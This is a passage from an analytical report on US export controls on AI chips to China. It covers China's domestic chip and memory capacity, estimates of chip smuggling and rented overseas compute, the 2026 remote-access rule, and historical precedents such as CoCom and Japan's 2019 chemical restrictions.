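However, the study counts relationships, so a new Chinese supplier counts as much as an irreplaceable American one. It also provides little evidence about countrywide controls on AI chips, because many of the listed companies are in telecommunications and transportation and the data end only a year after the October 2022 rule. Judging whether Chinese suppliers are good enough in AI chips requires looking at what they can make.

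### Processors

TSMC made Huawei's first big AI chip, the Ascend 910, in 2019. ITIF (2025) argues that the controls then sped up China's progress. Huawei moved production to the mainland, and by 2022 it had the 910B, which was slightly better than the original.

Some later Ascend chips relied on foreign manufacturing. According to congressional testimony cited by The Cipher Brief, Huawei used shell companies to get TSMC to make about 2 million processor dies. Each 910C chip contains two dies, so these could have supplied up to 1 million chips. Chips made with these dies added to Huawei's sales but were not evidence of what Chinese factories could produce.

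The stockpile helps explain why estimates of Huawei's output differ so much. Kessler of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 805,000, including chips with TSMC dies. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, and that Cambricon, a smaller Chinese competitor, planned to make 500,000 chips. Both companies depend largely on SMIC to reach those targets.

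Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to print its finest patterns in several passes, which takes longer and creates more defects. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 40% of Huawei's newest AI processors were usable, up from 20% a year earlier. That December, Bloomberg put the usable share of Cambricon's chips at about 20%. CSIS reported that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month on its 7-nanometer process by the end of 2025.

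SMIC also has a newer process that is roughly comparable to TSMC's 5-nanometer generation. According to the Asia Society essay *America's technology siege is working*, the process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's and has about a third of the yield. If that cost difference is per wafer, each usable chip costs more than four times as much as TSMC's. State support can cover the extra cost for a while, but making defective chips still takes up scarce factory time.

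Huawei's chip designs are improving faster than its supply. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that, at its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei moved up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months. According to specifications Huawei announced in 2025, the 960 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 16,000, roughly equal to the H200's, compared with about 8,000 for the current 950 series.

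But Huawei also cut the number of chips in the planned 960 cluster from 15,488 to 4,096. Experts cited in 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026) attribute the change to shortages of manufacturing capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, said the company couldn't meet even Chinese demand and had no room to expand abroad in the short term.

### High-bandwidth memory

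Chinese companies stockpiled Samsung's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the United States restricted it in December 2024. As those stockpiles run down, the companies need a Chinese source, and CXMT is the main candidate. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT could make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026.

The next table shows how memory can limit output even when processors are plentiful. The example is a chip like the 910C, with two dies and eight memory stacks. The number of wafers is invented, and each wafer is assumed to hold 80 dies.

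| Input | Annual supply | Needed per chip | Chips it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 100,000 wafers × 80 dies × 40% yield = 3.2 million | 2 | 1.6 million |
| HBM stacks | 2 million | 8 | 250,000 |

In this example, doubling the memory supply would add 250,000 finished chips, but doubling SMIC's yield would add none. Leftover stocks of foreign HBM would raise the total only until they ran out. Designers can also use fewer memory stacks per chip, but the chip then runs large models more slowly.

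Huawei said in 2025 that its 950 series chips would use memory it had developed itself. One of those chips, the 950DT, is now in use, so at least some of this memory is in production. The shortage Huawei described in September suggests that there isn't enough of it.

### Design software

China still relies heavily on American vendors for chip design software. In April 2025 the state news agency Xinhua put the combined share of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA in the Chinese market at more than 70%. Chinese companies such as Empyrean sell tools for only parts of the design process. This dependence affects future chips more than current output, because a factory can keep making a chip whose design is finished.

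In May 2025, the United States told the three vendors to stop selling to China without licenses, then lifted the restriction in early July as part of a trade deal. The five or six weeks were too short to show how well Chinese designers could manage without the software, but the restriction gave them a reason to try alternatives.

### Chipmaking equipment

Chinese toolmakers have gained market share, partly because Beijing requires chipmakers to use their equipment. In December 2025 Reuters reported that chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity had to show that at least half of their equipment would be Chinese. Press reports the next month put the Chinese share of equipment at 35% in 2025, up from 25% in 2024. The Cipher Brief notes that spending on chipmaking equipment in China rose more than 53% in early 2025, while total investment in chips fell slightly.

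The controls gave chipmakers a commercial reason to go along with this. A November 2024 CSIS report, republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), describes how Chinese chipmakers were "designing out" American machines because they no longer trusted American companies to keep supplying them. The replacements came from other foreign countries as well as China, so some of the dependence moved to America's allies, as in the New York Fed study.

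A share measured in money also doesn't show which machines still come from abroad. Chinese companies are fairly strong in cleaning and etching equipment but weak in inspection and lithography. A factory with 90% Chinese equipment still can't make chips if it can't get the foreign machines it needs for the other 10%.

Lithography is the largest gap. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine with help from former ASML engineers. The machine could produce extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. After that, China would still need to develop a fleet of machines that run reliably and continuously. A Chinese version of the older immersion lithography machines that SMIC now depends on would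 probably increase chip output more in the next few years. SMIC was testing one in 2025.

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has set a goal of more than 70% self-sufficiency across the whole chip supply chain by 2028. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that this might be achievable for older components and packaging but is "not credible" for the most advanced chips. The two views may be compatible, because the supply chain could average 70% while still relying almost entirely on foreign suppliers for the hardest steps.

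### What limits output now?

Shortages of HBM and advanced foundry capacity both seem to be holding back Chinese AI chips. HBM is probably the tighter limit for the most powerful ones, as the table suggests. SMIC's factories are nearly full, which affects a wider range of products because AI chips and phone processors compete for the same capacity.

Both shortages stem from a lack of equipment. CXMT needs machines to make and stack memory, and SMIC needs them to process more wafers and raise yields. In The Cipher Brief, James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, calls access to advanced equipment the fundamental constraint on China's production of AI chips. Design software and extreme ultraviolet machines would become the tighter limits later, if China tried to make smaller, denser chips.

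More money can't quickly remove these limits. A chipmaker that orders a Chinese machine has to install it, adjust it and raise its yield, which can take many months even when the machine works well.

### Huawei's chips at DeepSeek

Huawei's chips can now do demanding work where they are available. On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published operating figures for its V4.1 Flash model, which it serves to users on Huawei's Ascend 950DT. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), the average request contained about 98,000 tokens. The median wait for an answer's first token was 277 milliseconds, and the rest arrived at about 138 tokens per second.

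Each Huawei card handled 929,600 input tokens per second, but the system had already processed and stored 97.2% of them, for example from earlier turns of the same conversation. The card's rate for new input was 26,030 tokens per second. That is still a useful speed, but without comparable figures for Nvidia's chips it doesn't show how far Huawei lags behind.

DeepSeek also calculated that each card earns about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, or roughly 1 million yuan over a year of continuous use. That revenue gives a company short of chips good reason to buy Huawei's even if Nvidia's are better.

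DeepSeek hasn't abandoned Nvidia, as the software framework it released in October supports both Nvidia and Huawei chips, TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) reports. Being able to switch makes DeepSeek less vulnerable to an American cutoff of chips for running models, whichever brand it currently uses. Switching helps less with training, where Chinese chips have struggled.

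Chinese labs have also tried to get more out of each chip. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) finds that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted toward methods that save computing power. Chinese developers also made more copies of public code for language models around major American policy changes. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The timing fits a response to the controls, but the success of models such as DeepSeek's may have attracted developers at the same time. Efficiency also doesn't necessarily reduce demand for chips, since people tend to use AI more when it's cheaper.

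### Do the controls backfire?

Two essays published by the Asia Society in early 2026 reach opposite conclusions. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, argues that the controls have "demonstrably accelerated" Chinese alternatives and cost American companies sales. *America's technology siege is working*, which criticizes Triolo by name, replies that China wanted self-sufficiency anyway and that the controls forced its companies to use worse products at a crucial time. The essays often discuss different products and sometimes different kinds of progress. Some of their claims are about demand for Chinese products, and others are about China's capacity to make them.

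| Claim | Chips or equipment? | Demand or capacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Triolo: factories denied foreign machines become "incubators" for Chinese toolmakers | Equipment | Demand now, capacity later |
| Triolo: controls slowed expansion at China's memory makers | Equipment | Capacity |
| Triolo: American chip sales keep Chinese developers using American software | Chips | Demand |
| *Siege*: controls pushed Chinese AI companies onto inferior hardware | Chips | Demand |
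| *Siege*: China can't make enough HBM or do enough advanced packaging | Chips, and the equipment behind them | Capacity |

Triolo's best argument is about equipment. A new machine improves when a factory uses it, finds its faults and sends the data back to the manufacturer. Chinese toolmakers had trouble getting that chance while their customers could buy from Applied Materials or Lam Research. Triolo adds that memory is a good place to start because it doesn't need the most advanced lithography, and toolmakers can apply what they learn there to processors. The rise in the Chinese equipment share and the response to the 2007 rule are both consistent with this account. Beijing's 50% requirement complicates it, because the requirement could have raised the share even without American controls. But Beijing would have found it harder to impose such a rule if chipmakers had trusted their foreign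 suppliers.

However, Triolo also says that the controls slowed innovation and expansion at CXMT and YMTC, China's leading memory companies, and deprived the world of capacity it needed. If so, they held back the supply of Chinese memory just as Huawei came to need it. Triolo counts this as a drawback, but for anyone who wants to limit China's AI chips, it is evidence that the controls work.

The *Siege* essay's claim about capacity is well supported. Huawei itself says that it can't make enough chips, and in the displacement model described earlier, imports during a shortage add to China's computing power. The essay's claim that Chinese chip designs wait at TSMC behind American orders is less convincing, because the American rules described earlier are meant to keep such designs out of TSMC altogether. The essay also argues for maintaining the controls only until American AI has spread through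 world markets, "before Chinese chipmakers become capable" of competing there.

The controls may not have caused all of China's shortage, because AI chips, HBM and packaging have been scarce in most of the world. But without the controls, SMIC and CXMT would almost certainly have more and better equipment, and Huawei could order from TSMC and SK Hynix. The controls have therefore probably kept China's output of AI chips lower than it would have been, while making its toolmakers stronger.

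Narrow rules on equipment exports may have given China time to prepare. American toolmakers persuaded officials to keep the rules narrow, which let the companies continue doing "a ton of business in China," a person familiar with the talks told The Wire China. The same person thought this might have been a mistake. Chinese factories learned that their supply was at risk while they could still buy most of what they wanted, so they had a reason to develop replacements and could keep running on foreign machines in the meantime.

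Loosening the equipment controls now might not undo the effect Triolo describes. Chinese factories have already tested and approved many Chinese machines, and Beijing's requirement would reserve about half of the equipment in new plants for domestic suppliers. More foreign machines in the other half would still help SMIC and CXMT expand, so loosening the controls could increase China's chipmaking capacity without winning back much of the demand American toolmakers have lost.

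## How much restricted computing power reaches China anyway?

Chinese companies have kept using American chips that they can't legally buy. Some rent them in data centers abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026, and others use chips smuggled into China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that the two routes together probably supply almost half of China's AI computing power.

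If that is roughly right, China still depends heavily on American chips after four years of controls. But smuggled chips give Washington little to bargain with because it already bans them, though it could enforce the ban better. Rented chips are different because someone outside China still controls them.

### Estimating what people hide

Researchers have to estimate smuggling from the cases that come to light. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) does this in two ways.

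The first estimate starts with the number of chips that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate channels in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI lowers that count because some allegations may be false, then divides it by the share of smuggling it thinks is detected. If the known cases involve 100,000 chips, the true total is 125,000 if 80% of smuggling is detected, but a million if only 10% is. Epoch AI allows for detection rates across that range, with a median of 25% that it bases partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

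Epoch AI's second method starts from the resale market inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer. The first method gives a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and the second gives about 700,000. The combined median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

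The next table compares this estimate with two earlier ones. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) produced the first, for 2024, and Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, extended it to 2025. Epoch AI converted all the numbers to H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
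| Zakaria | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates are closer to each other than their wide ranges suggest, but they aren't independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modeled much of its second method on CNAS's method. If CNAS misjudged the number of sellers, all three could be wrong in the same direction.

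### The 1.5 gigawatts

In November 2026, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug et al., 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gave a larger estimate: more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The number comes from the firm's own model of where every AI chip is made and sent. In December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) added some public evidence. It reports that suppliers consistently ship more AI chips than data centers outside China appear to install, and it points to a huge gap in trade statistics.

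China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. This gap can arise even if both figures are correct and all the servers are legal, because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it is shipping the product. Suppose Taiwan sends $1 million of servers directly to China and $99 million to Malaysia, and Malaysian companies then sell $74 million of those to China. Taiwan will report $1 million in exports to China, and China will report $75 million in imports from Taiwan.

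Trade records also differ for ordinary reasons. Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value of a shipment, while exporters usually don't, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that such mismatches are normal, and that the customs category includes general-purpose servers, which China is free to buy.

The article's better evidence is the price of the servers. Those on the Malaysian and Indonesian routes averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, more than the average server that Taiwan ships to the United States, and the average rose sharply in 2026. Ordinary servers cost far less, so many of these must have held AI chips. Licensed H200s probably don't explain the price, since American rules required them to pass through the United States on their way to China. But an average price can't identify the chips in any one server. The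 article uses only public statistics to estimate the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

A narrower comparison gives a smaller number. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling may also not explain all of that gap, because Malaysia could have recorded some of the servers as exports to Singapore or Hong Kong.

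Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives a maximum of 1.5 million chips for 1.5 gigawatts, which allows one kilowatt per chip. A data center needs more than that because it also has to power the rest of the server and the cooling. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts each, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s. If the chips were all B200s, a Blackwell model, and needed 2 kilowatts each, it would run 750,000. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so these would equal about 1.7 million H100s.

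The SemiAnalysis figure is well above Epoch AI's median and near the top of its range. Some of the difference is probably because Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, while SemiAnalysis's includes most of 2026. If the $11 billion were all spent on eight-chip B200 servers at $400,000 each, it would buy about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Adding that to Epoch AI's 660,000 gives nearly 1.2 million, which is within the range for 1.5 gigawatts. This is rough arithmetic, but it suggests both estimates could be about right.

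### Court cases and Huang's testimony

Epoch AI's list of known diversion cases comes to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and nearly nine-tenths of that involves two companies.

In the larger case, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro in March 2026 with smuggling AI servers to China. They allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company, though the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million of them reaching China. Grunewald points out that the reported buyer, a firm in Bangkok, would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity to run the servers, while all of Thailand has a few hundred.

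The other is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said that after visiting more warehouses it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Without Megaspeed, Epoch AI's list would shrink by about 40%, though Epoch AI had already allowed for the chance that none of the missing chips went to China.

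Few of the allegations have led to convictions. One case that ended in a plea deal involved 1,776 H100s. The head of Aperia, a Singaporean company linked to about 10,000 chips, has pleaded not guilty.

Public records show even less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, documented only 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, together worth $13.4 million. It says this almost certainly understates the volume. In October 2026 Malaysian officials stopped a single suspect shipment worth nearly as much, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

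Jensen Huang had said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), adds that no company could stop smuggling alone. In it, he said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that he had not thought Megaspeed was doing so. The testimony gives no estimate of how many chips got through, but Huang's admission makes it hard to keep arguing that smuggling is negligible, since Nvidia had the strongest commercial reason to make that argument.

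### Renting, and the rule against it

Megaspeed's main business was legal. It put Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. American rules generally allowed this as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China.

Kok and colleagues, cited earlier, estimate that rented capacity supplied roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies before November 2026. That capacity could have grown a great deal. King (2026) calculates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents American designers sold from 2022 through 2025 are available for rent. If Chinese customers rented a tenth of those, they would have 900,000, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling.

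The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center abroad if the sender knows that the data center will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is in one of those countries, as with a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance.

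According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP). An H200's TPP is 15,824, so the limit is about 758 H200s, or about 214 of Nvidia's B300s. Both numbers are well below the few thousand H800s that DeepSeek reportedly used to train an earlier model. The count includes data centers linked to work as one system, which makes sense for a rule aimed mainly at training, since training a large model requires many connected chips.

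A data center owner also needs a license to start serving such customers after the chips arrive. The Bureau reviews applications case by case, so it can still approve some rentals. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for social media users, reasoning that they don't pose the same threat.

A second part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. So Microsoft could equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, but a Malaysian company would need one.

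The deadlines are short:

- Qualifying shipments already on their way on November 19 can finish by December 21, 2026.
- The public can comment until January 19, 2027.
- Data centers that already supply Chinese customers above the limit have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or stop. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions."

The Bureau normally writes its own rules, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote this one. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

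### The first weeks

The rule immediately disrupted data center plans. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order, and some data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the article by Nanos and colleagues, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of delayed or canceled AI cloud business since the rule.

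President Trump added to the uncertainty on November 20 by saying the United States would not allow data centers "to go into other countries because China will take all of them," according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). He gave no details. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures.

The effect on Chinese AI models will take longer to appear. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, the Chinese lab that develops the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. This forecast describes the worst case and comes from people with an interest in how Washington sees the rule. But if it is accurate, Moonshot can't quickly replace its rented chips with Huawei's, which makes it vulnerable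 in Keohane and Nye's sense.

Financing documents reported by Bloomberg and cited by Grunewald indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese labs may move their training to the mainland and run finished models in overseas data centers. Chinese chips are weakest at training, so this would increase demand for Nvidia chips inside China while Nvidia is no longer shipping licensed ones, and smugglers could then charge more. Epoch AI thinks tighter controls had this effect in 2025, when smuggling grew after Washington restricted the H20.

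### Is it better to rent than to sell?

A week before the rule took effect, Patel and colleagues argued that restricting remote access could damage American interests. They write that when Chinese labs use chips outside China, American companies earn the profits, China has slightly less reason to use its own chips, and the United States can watch what the labs are doing and cut them off "almost instantly." A buyer who owns chips keeps them after a cutoff.

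The argument about cutoffs is sound but incomplete, because Washington has to act through the companies that rent out the chips. It can give orders to an American cloud company, but it has much less direct control over a Malaysian company that already has its chips. The November rule threatens such a company mainly with the loss of future shipments. That threat should be enough to make a company comply if it wants to expand, but it should matter less to one that has finished building.

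A data center's owner may also depend on its tenant. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took the company's Malaysian business as collateral. If an owner has one large Chinese customer and owes that customer money, ending the lease could ruin the owner, so it will look for reasons not to end it. Hirschman described the same problem among exporters.

Rented chips are easier to monitor. The company renting them out knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, which is enough to notice a large training run, though not necessarily to learn what the model is for. But the government learns these things only if someone is required to report them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses this computing power without something like banks' "know your customer" checks. For example, the Commerce Department began investigating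 the company Megaspeed in 2024, yet in late 2025 Nvidia's auditors still couldn't account for more than a third of Megaspeed's chips. The new rule's licensing and reporting requirements may provide some of the missing information.

Opponents of renting argue that it defeats the purpose of the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train models that support weapons development, cyberattacks and espionage. A rented H200 trains a model just as well as an owned one, and a company that loses access keeps the models it has already trained, so even an instant cutoff only stops future work. A cutoff would do much less harm to a lab that has just finished a training run than to one that is halfway through.

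Whether renting is a good idea depends on what it replaces. If China would otherwise buy the same number of chips, renting gives it the same computing power for now and gives Washington more leverage. If China would otherwise have no such chips, Washington still gains leverage, but renting adds to China's computing power. Smuggling is worst for Washington, because China gets the computing power and nobody outside can withdraw it.

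Restricting rentals while still licensing H200 sales, as Washington did in November, is therefore hard to justify on grounds of leverage. Case-by-case review lets Washington approve some rentals later in return for concessions, but landlords and lenders may not want to build or finance data centers that depend on such approvals.

### The Remote Access Security Act and location checks

The November rule regulates renting indirectly, through the movement of chips and changes in their use abroad, so it seems not to cover chips that never leave the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can legally build a data center in America and use it from abroad. On November 12, a group of senators asked the Commerce Department to address American subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the Bureau's claims about whether past rentals were legal could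 be challenged.

The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House, would let the Bureau control remote access the way it controls exports. That would give the restrictions a firmer legal basis and could extend them to data centers in the United States. It would also require far more supervision, because a customs officer can inspect a shipment once, but someone has to keep checking a data center's customers for as long as it operates. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes restrictions on remote access as a shift from blocking individual shipments to managing how companies accumulate and use computing power over time.

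Location checks are meant to deal with smuggling. In one method, a server at a known place sends a chip a coded message and measures how long the chip takes to answer. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. The island of Hainan, the nearest Chinese territory with data centers, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and light would take about 13 milliseconds to get there and back. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds therefore can't be in Hainan. A slow answer is weaker evidence of where the chip is, because a congested network can delay the answer from a nearby chip.

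The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require some form of location check on controlled chips. Nvidia has already developed Fleet Intelligence, which Huang said helps detect smuggling. Regular location checks might have shown within days whether Megaspeed's 50,000 chips were missing. They wouldn't have shown that Alibaba was using its other chips, because a chip in Malaysia would be located there no matter who was renting it.

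Location checks would give Washington some of the knowledge about sold chips that it could have if they were rented out, but not the power to end access. A chip that the seller could switch off remotely would provide both. Chinese buyers would have good reason to refuse such a chip, since Beijing summoned Nvidia in 2025 over the possibility that the H20 could report its location.

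## What have other export restrictions done to dependence?

The US chip controls are too recent, and Washington has changed them too often, to show what happens when a government restricts exports of a product for years and then eases the restriction. Several older restrictions did last for years before being eased, and they show how far buyers had moved to other suppliers by then and whether they came back.

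### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep weapons and advanced civilian technology from the Soviet Union and its allies. Its members, eventually 17, kept common lists of restricted goods and all had to agree on exceptions.

Computers were among the most important goods that CoCom restricted. In the late 1960s the Soviet bloc decided to copy IBM's System/360 instead of developing its own designs further, and its first copies came out in 1972, eight years after IBM announced the original. The bloc had never bought most of its computers from the West, so comparing the Western share of its supply before and after the controls would show little. It depended more on Western designs than on Western machines, and copying them kept it dependent. Western analysts generally thought that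 the Soviet lag in computing had grown by the 1980s. CoCom's controls don't explain all of that lag, because Soviet factories also made poor versions of many goods that nobody restricted.

The United States did worse when it acted alone. In 1978 it began requiring licenses to export oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, and it tightened the rules in 1981. By its own account, the American company Caterpillar had held about 85% of the Soviet market for large tractors and pipelaying machines, with Komatsu of Japan supplying most of the rest. Within a few years their positions had reversed. The Soviet Union still depended on imported machines as much as before, but the United States no longer controlled the supply.

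CoCom loosened its computer rules in 1990 and dissolved in 1994. Russian buyers switched to Western personal computers, and production of Soviet copies of IBM computers soon ended. Russian companies that still designed processors had TSMC make them in Taiwan, until TSMC stopped supplying Russia in 2022. So lifting the controls restored dependence, even after four decades of restrictions. But the collapse of the Soviet state had also ended its funding for domestic computers, whereas China's government is still spending heavily on its chip industry.

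### Satellites

In the late 1990s, a congressional investigation found that two American satellite makers had helped China work out why its rockets were failing. Congress responded by moving commercial satellites onto the State Department's list of controlled weapons, starting in March 1999. After that, even sales to allies needed weapons licenses, and a European satellite with a controlled American part could not be launched on a Chinese rocket.

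According to the Satellite Industry Association, the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from about 63% in the late 1990s to a little over 40% in the following decade. European manufacturers advertised satellites as "ITAR-free," meaning free of parts covered by the American weapons rules, and by 2007 China was launching some of them. US officials later found that an American company had supplied controlled parts for these satellites. The company paid a penalty in 2013, and the European manufacturer, Thales Alenia Space, gave up the product line. All but a few components of the satellite had been fairly easy to make without American parts.

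The controls probably don't explain the whole decline. Commercial orders dropped after the telecom crash of 2001, and the euro was weak when the rules took effect, which made European satellites cheaper. Companies also order so few large satellites each year that a handful of contracts can change the shares a lot.

In 2014 the United States moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's more flexible list, though it still barred sales to China. The American share of revenue is a poor measure of the change's effect. It had already risen above half before 2014, largely because the figures include US government satellites, which foreign companies had little chance of building. SpaceX's mass production of satellites later transformed the industry for reasons unrelated to the change. European space agencies have continued to fund "non-dependence" in critical components, even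 though their countries are American allies and the worst restrictions are gone.

### Japan's chip chemicals

In July 2019 Japan stopped letting its companies ship three chemicals to South Korea under bulk licenses. Exporters had to apply for individual licenses instead, which could take 90 days. Tokyo cited weaknesses in South Korea's own export controls, while Seoul saw retaliation for court rulings on forced labor during the Second World War. Figures from the Korea International Trade Association show what happened to Japan's share of South Korean imports:

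| Chemical | Use | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | Etching and cleaning chips | 42% | 8% |
| Photoresist | Light-sensitive coating for printing circuits | 93% | 77% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | Flexible screens | 45% | 33% |

Japan began approving some shipments within weeks, and South Korea's chipmakers never had to stop production. But the threat alone was enough to make them look for other suppliers. About six months later, the South Korean company Soulbrain announced that it could supply very pure hydrogen fluoride in volume, and the government spent heavily on replacing Japanese materials. Photoresist for the most advanced chips was much harder to replace, because small differences in its chemistry can ruin a circuit pattern.

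The shares also overstate the change. South Korea became less dependent on shipments from Japan, but it partly replaced that dependence with other kinds. Some of the replacement photoresist came from a Belgian company that a Japanese manufacturer partly owned, and South Korean producers of hydrogen fluoride import much of their raw material from China.

Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, after a new South Korean president sought better relations, and put South Korea back on its list of trusted destinations that July. By then the chipmakers had tested and approved other suppliers of hydrogen fluoride, so they had little to gain from switching back.

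### The rare earth shock of 2010

Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, lighting, electronics and weapons. In September 2010 Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler that had rammed two of its coast guard ships near disputed islands, and rare earth shipments from China to Japan stopped soon afterward. The stoppage lasted nearly two months, according to Ifri's *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (2012).

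China denied imposing an embargo, and *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?* questions the usual account. China had cut its worldwide export quota for 2010 by 40%, and exporters had nearly used it up by September. Ifri, a French think tank, therefore suggested at the time that shipments might have fallen even without an embargo. But ChinaTalk's *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions* describes a Japanese government survey from that month in which all 31 companies in the trade reported obstacles, mostly because of sudden changes at Chinese customs. A used-up quota would not explain those changes well.

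The worldwide quotas did more lasting damage than the stoppage. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) finds that rare earth prices outside China rose to 10 to 45 times their earlier level. They stayed high for about five years, until China relaxed its restrictions in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

The study then examines how the shock affected industries that use rare earths, comparing more exposed industries with less exposed ones in the same country. It measures exposure by how much of each element an industry needs and how hard that element is to replace. Outside China, more exposed industries patented more ways to use less rare earth material or none. An industry one standard deviation more exposed than average also gained 0.35 percentage points in annual export growth from 2010 to 2018, compared with 2002 to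 2009. Similar industries in China had no such gain, even though they had plenty of rare earths.

Alfaro and colleagues explain this with a model in which companies have a strong reason to use an input more efficiently when it is expensive and hard to replace. In the model, the restrictions badly hurt foreign industry and benefit China if technology stays fixed, but almost all of the foreign losses disappear once companies can innovate. The gain in exports was modest, though, and using an input more efficiently is different from finding another source of it.

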